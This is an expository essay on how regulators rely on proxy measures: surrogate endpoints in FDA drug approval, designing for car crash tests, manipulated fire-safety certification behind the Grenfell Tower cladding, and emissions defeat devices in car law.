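In December 2008 the FDA asked companies to rule out a large increase in heart risk before it would approve new drugs for type 2 diabetes. It set limits on the *risk ratio*, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the drug divided by the rate without it. The upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval had to be below 1.8 before approval and eventually below 1.3. A company that estimated a ratio of 1.1, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.5, could sell the drug but would usually have to run a larger trial afterwards to narrow the interval.

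The resulting trials mostly found that the new drugs did not increase these events overall. They also found differences that would not have shown up in HbA1c: saxagliptin raised hospital admissions for heart failure, while empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38 percent. The 1.3 rule was expensive, but it led to the discovery of a major benefit that companies had not been required to look for. In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the rule with broader requirements for safety data.

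### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval, the FDA's formal route for less certain surrogates, came out of the AIDS epidemic. People with HIV were dying while they waited for long trials to finish, and activists protested at the agency's headquarters in 1988. The FDA created the route in 1992, and Congress wrote it into law in 2012, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval*.

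Accelerated approval covers serious or life-threatening conditions. The U.S. Code allows it when a drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or an early clinical result that is reasonably likely to predict a later one. The company can then sell the drug but must run a *confirmatory trial* to check the benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

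The history of HIV drugs shows both the danger and the promise of relying on surrogate endpoints. Researchers first used counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or after their condition worsened. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92 percent of those assigned to it were alive, compared with 94 percent of those assigned to wait. Researchers later found that the amount of virus in the blood was a much better guide, and the FDA eventually accepted it as a basis for regular approval. Combinations of drugs that suppressed the virus turned HIV into a condition people could live with for decades.

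Since 2018 the FDA has published a list of surrogates it has accepted or expects to accept, as Congress required in 2016. Each entry names the disease, the patients, the type of drug, the measurement and the kind of approval it can support. HbA1c appears for regular approval and amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, for accelerated approval in Alzheimer's disease. The list gives companies advance notice, but it omits the evidence behind each surrogate, and officials still decide case by case whether to accept a surrogate.

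Regulators also have to decide how large a change in a surrogate endpoint is enough. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise it to at least 10 percent of normal to offer a likely benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the agency approved eteplirsen in 2016 even though it had produced less than 1 percent, and that its maker did not supply confirmatory results by the deadline.

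Such delays were common. In 2022, government inspectors found that of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials running past their original completion dates. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. The FDA gave the lymphoma drug pralatrexate accelerated approval in 2009, and its confirmatory trial is due to finish in 2030.

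In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw drugs faster. Under the old procedure, the FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, after proposing to do so. It used its new power to withdraw the cancer drug Pepaxto in seven months.

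### What the confirmatory trials found

Most accelerated approvals go to cancer drugs. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (JAMA, 2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years to see whether the promised benefits appeared. They counted a drug as beneficial if it improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial.

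Only 43 percent of the 46 accelerated approvals showed a clinical benefit, according to *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research. Another 41 percent showed none, and the rest had no results yet. Yet the FDA had converted 63 percent of the 46 to regular approvals, at least nine of them without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In a wider group of 48 conversions, Liu and colleagues found that 29 were based on surrogate endpoints.

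A drug may benefit patients even if trials fail to show it. Trials often let patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. Some trials are also too small to detect a modest gain. These problems justify caution in judging individual drugs, but they do not justify treating an unconfirmed benefit as confirmed.

Similar problems appear outside cancer. *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) describes another JAMA study led by Ian Liu, which covered 50 vaccines and drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. By the end, the FDA had converted 19 to regular approval, three had left the market, and 28 still had accelerated approval. Ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogates, and in seven cases the later trial used the same endpoint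 as the first.

A second trial using the same surrogate can show whether the drug's effect on that surrogate is repeatable, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the surrogate is valid. Liu also pointed out that after conversion the FDA can no longer demand a trial with clinical outcomes, and the company has little reason to risk one.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, clears amyloid plaque from the brain. Many researchers believe that plaque starts a chain of damage that leads to Alzheimer's disease, so removing it ought to slow mental decline. Biogen tested this in two large trials of nearly identical design. It stopped both in March 2019, after an early analysis predicted failure. The fuller data it analysed later showed that the drug had reduced plaque in both trials, but that the higher dose had slowed decline in only one, by 22 percent, or about 0.4 points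 on an 18-point scale.

In November 2020, none of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the evidence showed the drug to be effective. In June 2021 the agency gave it accelerated approval because it judged that clearing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned. Regulators usually accept a surrogate because clinical results would take too long, but the FDA already had clinical results for this drug, and they conflicted. About four in ten patients on the higher dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, most without symptoms.

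Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It said that it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's drugs and denied that safety or effectiveness had influenced the decision. When sales ended that November, no one had confirmed or refuted the drug's benefit.

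Plaque may still be a partly useful surrogate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight plaque-clearing antibodies tested in large trials, of which only two, lecanemab and donanemab, showed signs of slowing mental decline. Their count excludes aducanumab's one favourable trial. Removing plaque seems to help modestly with some drugs, but a scan cannot show which ones.

### The case for surrogates

If regulators wait for certainty, patients with a fatal disease can die before a useful drug arrives. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia. Merck credits accelerated approval with making the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life by 2022. That averages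 about three and a half months each, though the gain must have varied greatly between patients and drugs.

*FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, by the National Organization for Rare Disorders, an American patient group, argues that these drugs are not held to a lower standard, because the FDA applies the same legal test to a different type of data. This describes the law correctly. But a drug's effect on tumour size is different from its effect on survival, and good evidence of the first can leave the second very uncertain.

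Surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop. A company usually applies for a patent before its main trials, so a ten-year trial uses up about half of a 20-year patent. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies invested less in treatments for early cancers, where survival trials take longest, and that the pattern was weaker where regulators accepted surrogates. Always requiring survival data might therefore discourage research on prevention and early treatment.

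After approval, however, a company already earning money from a drug has little to gain from a trial that might remove it from the market. Between 2018 and 2021, the main US public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose confirmatory trials were late. Accelerated approval is easiest to defend when patients have few alternatives, the effect on the surrogate is large and a confirmatory trial has already enrolled many of its patients. Aducanumab greatly reduced plaque, but its confirmatory trial had not begun when the drug was approved.

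### FDA policy in 2026

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful main, or *pivotal*, trials. Congress let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence in 1997, and many drugs have since reached the market that way. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced in February that one trial would now be the norm. Makary then led the FDA, and Prasad was another senior official there. The confirmatory evidence might come from laboratory studies of how the drug works, or from trials in a related disease. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

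A second trial greatly reduces the chance of approving a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in a single trial. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 really work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time:

| Requirement | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless drugs as a share of all that pass |
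|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| Two trials | 81 | about 0.6 | 0.7% |

Strong confirmatory evidence can close much of this gap, because it means the drug was already more likely to work before the trial began. The FDA accepts this logic in its draft guidance of June 2026, where it warns that the usual standard may be too weak for a drug that is unlikely to work and allows a looser one where other evidence is strong. But even two trials would not have exposed a bad surrogate, because encainide would have suppressed extra heartbeats no matter how many trials were run.

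In the draft guide, the FDA prefers a clinical endpoint "when feasible" and calls a surrogate an alternative. Companies that use a surrogate must justify its link to a clinical outcome. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this could signal a broader change in attitude towards accelerated approval. The public comment period closed in September, and the FDA still lists the guide as a draft.

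The agency still approves cancer drugs based on surrogate endpoints. According to OncLive's *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026), the agency gave accelerated approval in November to an amivantamab injection for advanced head and neck cancer after tumours shrank in 42 percent of patients. A confirmatory trial was already under way, in line with the 2022 reform.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues assessed that reform in an April 2026 report for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that evaluates the benefits and prices of medicines. They found that the FDA had withdrawn 25 cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021, and that confirmatory results were arriving sooner. Their other evidence came largely from interviews with 15 people or groups, including companies, insurers and patient organisations. That evidence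 is a better guide to opinion about the reform than to its effect on patients' health.

They consider the choice of surrogates the main unsolved scientific problem. The FDA has no process for reconsidering a surrogate after a confirmatory trial fails, so another company may rely on the same measurement. ICER wants the agency to state publicly, before such a trial, how much clinical improvement it expects from a given change in the surrogate, and to publish a review if the improvement does not appear. Congress would probably have to change the law first, because the FDA must keep confidential much of what companies tell it during drug development.

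## Designing for the test and preparing the sample

A surrogate endpoint can mislead even when everyone running the trial is honest. Another problem arises because manufacturers know in advance what a test will measure. A company may sell exactly the product that the laboratory tested, but put its effort only into what the test measures. This is *designing for the test*, and it is usually lawful. Or a company may submit a sample that differs from what it sells, or publish its good results and withhold the bad ones. This is *preparing the sample*, and it usually means deceiving someone. (Software that recognises a test has the same effect as a special sample, although every car sold contains it.)

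A regulator can respond to products designed for the test by measuring more. But a broader test doesn't help against a specially prepared sample. To guard against that, the regulator has to choose the sample and see every result.

### Why effort follows the measurement

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how the amount of money in Britain moved with incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for a new way of controlling credit, but it broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart made a half-joking remark about this for a 1975 conference in Australia, later reprinted in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In the usual wording, which Steele (1999) quotes in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a statistical pattern tends to break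 down when someone uses it for control. Steele adds that the pattern may be genuine but depends on the arrangements in force when people collected the data, and those can change.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, which corrupted the statistic, or by getting a burglar to confess to many old burglaries in return for a lighter sentence, which corrupted justice as well.

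Neither law explains how much effort will move, or when. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked this out for a worker with several tasks. In one version, a homeowner hires a builder. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. The model makes three assumptions:

1. An hour of attention costs the builder the same whichever task it goes to.
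2. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and will divide them as the owner asks.
3. The job is worthless to the owner if the builder takes no care at all.

Now the owner adds a bonus for punctuality. An extra hour earns the builder money only if it is spent on speed, so the builder takes every hour away from care. The owner does better to pay a fixed fee, however accurately they can measure punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why critics of paying teachers by test scores might be right to prefer a flat salary.

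The argument carries over to cars. Suppose a manufacturer has ten units of reinforcement to divide between the driver's front corner, which a rating body tests, and the passenger's front corner, which nobody tests. On either side, the first unit would prevent 19 deaths over the life of the model, the second 17, the third 15, and so on down to one for the tenth. (For simplicity, the passenger seat is always occupied.)

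| Units on the driver's side | Units on the passenger's side | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75 + 75 = 150 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 + 36 = 72 |

If the manufacturer would have used all ten units anyway and split them evenly, a rating for the driver's side alone leads to 50 more deaths. But if it would have used only four units without a rating, the same one-sided rating saves 28 lives, even though the passenger gets nothing. So whether a narrow test does harm depends on whether it mostly redirects existing effort or creates new effort. In either case, rating both sides would be better.

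The model's all-or-nothing result is also too extreme for most products. Manufacturers have reasons other than ratings to protect passengers, including the risk of lawsuits, and some work improves both measured and unmeasured safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when doing one task makes the other easier.

### How crash ratings work

Car safety ratings are a good test of this argument because they reward results beyond what the law requires. In 1979 NHTSA began the New Car Assessment Program, in which it crashed cars into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour. That was five more than Standard 208 then required, and it meant 36 percent more energy in the crash. A car that did badly could still be sold, but buyers could compare its results with those of its rivals, and from the 1994 model year NHTSA presented the results as star ratings.

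Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 earned four a few months later. The third main programme belongs to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers. In 1995 it began rating cars in a "moderate overlap" test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

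The moderate overlap test became easy for manufacturers to pass. By 2016 most models had earned a good rating for more than a decade, and no vehicle had earned anything less for over four years, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). A test that every car passes no longer helps buyers choose between cars, and it gives manufacturers no reason to improve. People were still dying in frontal crashes, including some that struck only the corner of the car.

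In 2012 IIHS therefore introduced the *small overlap* test, which reproduces what happens when the front corner of a car hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. The speed is still 40 miles per hour, but only 25 percent of the car's width hits the rigid barrier. The impact misses most of the main energy-absorbing structure at the front of the car, so the wheel and surrounding parts can be pushed back towards the driver's legs. IIHS rated eight of the first 11 cars it tested, all midsize luxury models, marginal or poor.

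### The passenger's side of the car

IIHS ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. Manufacturers responded quickly, and by mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

IIHS researchers next checked whether the passenger had benefited too. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the other side. IIHS published the ratings they would have received:

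| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The driver and passenger sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly different with the bumper covers off. In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches (33 centimetres) further into the passenger's space than into the driver's, and the door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

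The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but a second crash showed that they too let the barrier intrude much further on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side only, which an inspector can't see. A design rule requiring matching structures would therefore have been hard to check by eye.

Some gaps in the table have causes other than a choice to neglect passengers. IIHS thought the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side of any car. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but the car lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front air bags.

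A second experiment suggests that the test itself is the most likely cause of the larger gaps. The researchers also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two models, the CR-V and the RAV4. Both would have earned a good rating, even though the RAV4 had done worst in the small overlap test. Many models are sold around the world, and in countries that drive on the left, testers run the moderate overlap test on the right-hand side of the car, where the driver sits. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to make both sides strong. But only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested the left side.

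This fits Goodhart's law closely. Before anyone rated small overlap crashes, a car's result on one side was a reasonable guide to its result on the other. Once ratings covered the driver's side, manufacturers changed that side separately, and its result became a weaker guide to the passenger side's.

It is less clear that passengers lost anything. The study compared the two sides of the same car, not the passenger's side with that of the previous model. It shows that passengers missed an improvement that drivers received, which is the "new effort" case in the example above. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. The omission still mattered, because more than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014, though not all in small overlap crashes.

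IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. In the first group, midsize cars, no structure was rated marginal or poor on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The remaining weaknesses were mostly in air bags and belts. Midsize cars are not a fair comparison with the small SUVs of 2016, but FenderBender (2018) reported closer results, in which five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating in April 2018, compared with one of seven two years earlier. By then a car needed at least an acceptable rating on that side to win the institute's highest award.

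These are small samples, and IIHS had warned the industry in mid-2016 that a rating might come. Even so, the speed of the change suggests that engineering had never been the obstacle. Manufacturers already knew how to protect the corner of a car, because they had done it on the side that IIHS tested.

### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

Several studies have found that cars with better test ratings are safer on the road, sometimes by a wide margin, which suggests that manufacturers do more than design for the tests.

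In a 1994 study, Charles Kahane of NHTSA compared the drivers in real head-on collisions. When a car that had done well in the American programme hit one of similar weight that had done badly, the driver of the better car had a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of death. Comparing drivers in the same crash is a good design because, even if careful people tend to buy highly rated cars, their care cannot explain much of the difference in risk.

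IIHS has studied its own ratings by comparing death rates across models. Drivers of vehicles rated good in the moderate overlap test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. In the side-impact test, drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. For the driver-side small overlap test, the reduction was only about 12 percent. A smaller effect would be expected there because the comparison covered all frontal crashes, and only some of them involve a small overlap.

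In Sweden, Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared cars with two and five Euro NCAP stars in two-car collisions. The risk of a fatal injury was 68 percent lower in the five-star cars, with a wide margin of error, but the risk of any injury was only 10 percent lower. Crash ratings are apparently a better guide to surviving a severe crash than to avoiding injury in a mild one, which makes sense because the test crashes are severe.

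Some of these researchers had an interest in the result, since IIHS was assessing its own tests and Tingvall had chaired Euro NCAP. The comparisons of death rates also can't fully separate the effect of a car's structure from the effects of its age, its equipment and its owner's habits. But the findings all agree in direction across different countries, tests and methods.

These studies are consistent with the small overlap study, because most of them measured how well drivers fared and so would hardly have shown neglect of the passenger. Crash ratings have probably saved many lives, even though manufacturers have to some extent designed for the tests. A rating body can tolerate this as long as it keeps looking for what its tests leave out and is free to change them. IIHS published the problem and began rating vehicles on it about a year later. NHTSA took from 1996 to 2000 to revise Standard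 208 in response to the air bag deaths, because it had to amend a binding rule.

Crash-rating bodies also generally choose their own cars, often by buying them from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to prepare a special sample. This is much easier under type approval, where the manufacturer supplies the sample.

### Daihatsu's air bags

Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker and Toyota subsidiary, admitted in April 2023 that it had cheated in side-impact tests. Engineers had altered the front-door lining in the test cars so that it would break more safely than the lining in the cars on sale. The case began with a whistleblower, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. A month later Daihatsu disclosed that in another side-impact test it had submitted results from one side of a car as if they came from the other.

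An independent committee then found 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). In all, the misconduct affected 64 models, 22 of them sold by Toyota. Fortune (2023) reported that the earliest case dated from 1989 and that the number of cases rose from 2014. Some of the irregularities were false written statements, for example about the speed of a test or which headrest the laboratory had struck.

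The most revealing cases involved air bags. In a car on the road, a sensor detects the crash and a control unit determines within milliseconds whether to fire the bag. For some models, Daihatsu's engineers did not have the finished control unit in time for the test, so they fitted a different one and fired the bag with a timer.

A test of this kind can show that the air bag protects the dummy if it inflates at the right moment, but not that the car will inflate it then. That timing is the part most likely to go wrong in an unfamiliar crash. NHTSA's 1997 sled test had the same gap, since it also fired the bag at a fixed time. But NHTSA announced that choice, explained what the test would miss and limited how long manufacturers could use it, whereas Daihatsu concealed its timer from the authority that relied on the result.

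Daihatsu later checked the affected cars. Toyota said that nearly all of them met the legal standards and that TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside testing company, had confirmed the checks. The exception was the Daihatsu Cast and its Toyota twin, whose doors might not unlock properly after a side impact, which could trap people inside or delay rescuers. Toyota's account is plausible, although the company had an interest in reassuring its customers. Engineers usually cut corners on certification because they expect the finished car to pass and have no time to prove it.

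That does not make the misconduct harmless. A test before sale is meant to catch the cases in which the engineers are wrongly confident, and the Cast appears to have been one. If the whistleblower had kept quiet, nobody outside the company would have had reason to look. Japan's transport ministry withdrew its approval for three small trucks in January 2024.

The committee blamed Daihatsu's management for development schedules that left no room for a failed test. ARY News reported that the committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, did not hold Toyota responsible. Toyota, which disclosed certification irregularities of its own in 2024, conceded that its growing orders for small cars since 2013 may have burdened Daihatsu. Engineers under this pressure face the choice that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Managers can see at once whether a model is late, but can't easily see whether engineers tested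 it properly.

### How a fire class came to stand for a safe wall

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It climbed the outside of the building through cladding that contractors had added a few years earlier. The cladding panels, called Reynobond 55 PE, had a three-millimetre core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The public inquiry found that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

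Clause B4(1) of the Building Regulations for England required a building's outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, considering the building's height, use and position, but it did not specify a test. The government published guidance on how to comply, called Approved Document B. Following it was not compulsory and did not guarantee that a wall was legal, though a builder could use it as evidence in court. In practice, designers and building inspectors often treated the guidance as the rule.

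For buildings with a floor more than 18 metres above the ground, the guidance offered two ways to comply. One was to test the complete wall under a standard called BS 8414, which meant building a full-size section, lighting a large fire at its base and measuring how far the fire spread. The other was to choose products by their fire performance, using an outer surface that reached either the British "Class 0" or the European class B, and insulation of "limited combustibility".

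The second route was cheaper and assessed the product's surface instead of the whole wall. A product could reach Class 0 by passing two small laboratory tests, which measured how much heat it gave off and how fast flames spread across its face. Aluminium does well in both. Neither test shows what happens on a tall building when the aluminium melts or bends and the fire reaches the plastic inside. After the fire, the government argued that another line in the guidance, on "filler material", had already covered the plastic core, but much of the industry had not read it that way.

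In 2001 the government paid for a full-scale test of a wall with a plastic core similar to the one in these panels, and the wall burned violently. The government did not publish the result, and Class 0 stayed in the guidance.

### The panel that failed

Arconic, which made Reynobond in France, sold it for use in two forms. Fabricators could rivet flat panels to a frame, or they could cut grooves in the panels, fold them into shallow trays, and hang them on hidden rails. These trays, called *cassettes*, were used on Grenfell Tower.

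In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms of the panel for Arconic. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reports that the riveted panel appeared to earn a European class B in Test 5A, but that the laboratory stopped Test 5B, of the cassette, after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing more than 400 kilowatts of heat, and gave the cassette no class.

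Even the class B result was doubtful. In 2016 Claude Wehrle, an Arconic manager, wrote to colleagues that the company had obtained class B by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish what the arrangement was, but it noted that the test left a gap of at least 50 millimetres behind the panel, while later tests used a more realistic 20 millimetres. It concluded that the sample was probably unrepresentative of real use and that Arconic knew this.

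Arconic dismissed the failed test as a freak result. Wehrle said Arconic's staff had expected cassettes to burn less than riveted panels because cassettes have fewer exposed edges. The Inquiry found this unconvincing. The grooves expose more of the core, the folded tray can trap molten plastic, and the metal skins can bend away from the core in a fire. Arconic could have repeated the test if it believed the result was a fluke, but it did not do so at the time. When it ran more fire tests on its panels in later years, none reached class B. It kept telling customers that the product was class B in either form.

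To sell the panels in Britain, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body whose approval builders trusted. It obtained one in January 2008. The steps that led to it show how a manufacturer can mislead a certifier without inventing a single number:

1. Arconic first sent British test results for a different version of Reynobond, with a fire-resistant core.
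2. It persuaded the BBA to certify the panel in general, without specifying how a builder would fix it to a wall.
3. When the BBA asked for fire data on the ordinary polyethylene version, Arconic sent the riveted result and called it the product's fire certificate.
4. It never mentioned the failed cassette test, although the application form asked for all relevant data from the past three years.

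The Inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette's performance. Wehrle refused to give evidence in person, citing a French law on disclosure to foreign proceedings, so this finding rests on a written statement and on unusually frank emails and other documents.

The BBA made a serious mistake of its own. Its project manager thought the method of fixing was irrelevant because the BBA was assessing only the panel as it left the factory. But nobody builds a wall from panels in that state, and the European test could not be run on one. The French laboratory's report also stated that class B applied only to the riveted form, so a careful reader would have asked for the report on the other form.

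According to the finished certificate, the panels could be regarded as Class 0. In April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor at Grenfell Tower, and Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architects. By then a class had replaced the legal question about the wall, and a certificate had replaced the class. The certificate was based on a test of riveted panels, which the tower would not have. Everyone who received it could believe that someone else had checked. In its earlier report, the Inquiry found that the walls did not comply with B4(1).

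### Two tests of insulation

The guidance also offered a second route, a full-scale fire test, which was far more representative, but companies abused it too. Most of the insulation behind the panels at Grenfell Tower was RS5000, a plastic foam made by Celotex. The foam could not meet the requirement for limited combustibility, so Celotex needed a complete wall containing it to pass the full-scale test.

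Celotex's first attempt, in early 2014, failed. The second passed that May. Testers judge such a wall largely by thermocouples, temperature sensors fixed at set heights. The wall fails if, within the first 15 minutes, a sensor about five metres above the opening of the fire chamber stays more than 600 degrees Celsius above its starting temperature for at least 30 seconds. For the second test, Celotex added six-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which resists fire. Inside Housing, a trade magazine, reported an expert's finding that the boards sat between the thermocouples.

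The published test report did not mention the boards. Celotex advertised RS5000 as suitable for tall buildings and did not withdraw the test until January 2018, after the fire. The Inquiry concluded that the company had set out dishonestly to mislead its customers. The sensors are in fixed positions, which helps make the test repeatable, but it also meant Celotex knew exactly where a little protection would most improve the result.

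A wall containing K15, a foam made by the rival company Kingspan, passed a full-scale test in 2005. Kingspan then changed how it made K15, and walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan still used the 2005 result to sell the foam for tall buildings until 2020. It presented K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general, which the result did not justify even for the original foam. A full-scale test applies only to the wall tested, with its particular panels, gaps and fire barriers.

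Kingspan points out that it had no role in the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, that K15 was only about 5 percent of the insulation bought for it, and that the contractors used it without the company's knowledge. The Inquiry agreed that the tower contained little K15, but examined the product closely because Kingspan's success in selling it had encouraged unethical practices among other suppliers of insulation for tall buildings. Celotex had developed RS5000 to compete with K15.

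## Defeat devices: products that recognise the test

Celotex passed its fire test with a wall that differed from the one it described to customers. A car maker can get an equally misleading result with the same cars it sells. A computer continuously adjusts a modern engine's pollution controls, so they can work well in test conditions and badly elsewhere. A laboratory could then test any car from a dealer and still not learn how much it pollutes on the road. The law calls such a design feature a *defeat device*. Such devices are hard to prohibit without also prohibiting the many adjustments that every engine needs.

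### The definitions and their exceptions

American regulations define an *auxiliary emission control device* as any "element of design" that senses temperature, speed, gear or "any other parameter" to adjust, delay or switch off part of the pollution control system. Modern cars have many such devices, and manufacturers must disclose them when they apply for approval. A device counts as a defeat device if it makes pollution control less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in "normal vehicle operation and use", unless an exception applies.

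The EU adopted almost the same words in 2007, but put the exceptions in a separate clause, so in EU law a defeat device can be lawful. An English judge, Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, found the EU definition "less than helpful" and divided it into six elements:

1. an element of design
2. that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter
3. for the purpose of changing the operation
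4. of any part of the emission control system,
5. and that reduces the system's effectiveness
6. in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

The third element, purpose, has caused the most trouble. The purpose could be to change how the system operates, which is true of every deliberate adjustment, or to perform better in the test, which is much harder to prove. On either reading, the definition does not require the car to exceed an emissions limit on the road.

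Both laws make an exception for starting the engine. A cold diesel may not fire properly if the computer feeds it exhaust gas in place of fresh air, so some emission controls have to stay off until it starts. But there is no sharp line between starting and warming up, and a car may be warming up for most of a short winter trip. The exception therefore covers only what starting requires.

Conditions "substantially included" in the official test are also exempt. If a device raises emissions in those conditions, the extra pollution counts towards the test result. For example, some NOx traps need a burst of extra fuel several times an hour to clean themselves, and the test includes these bursts. However, "substantially" is open to interpretation. A manufacturer could argue that the old European cycle covered motorway driving because the car briefly reached motorway speed, but that brief period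 shows little about emissions over an hour at that speed.

The widest exception is for protecting the engine. If an engine overheats or a sensor fails, the computer may have to shut off a control at once to prevent a breakdown in traffic. American law allows a device that protects the vehicle from damage or accident. The EU requires that it protect the engine "against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle", in words that the Court of Justice of the European Union has had to interpret several times. Most pollution controls cause some wear, so on a loose reading a manufacturer could justify switching off almost anything. It could even gain from fitting cheap parts, since a weak valve needs more protection than a strong one. (American law has a further exception for ambulances and fire engines, which must not lose power because a filter is full.)

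### American cases before 2015

The first devices were simple switches. In 1972 EPA issued a circular prohibiting defeat devices, and the next year it accused Volkswagen of failing to disclose two temperature-sensing switches that affected pollution control. About 25,000 cars of the 1973 model year had them. EPA's test room was never colder than 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 degrees Celsius), so a switch that acted only in cold weather had no effect on the result. Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle the case and did not admit wrongdoing.

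General Motors exploited a different gap in the test, perhaps unintentionally. Its Cadillacs with a 4.9-litre engine tended to stall when the heating or air conditioning was on, so its engineers programmed the engine to burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the driver used either. This raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as 10 grams per mile, against a limit of 3.4, but the cars passed because the official test ran with the air conditioner off.

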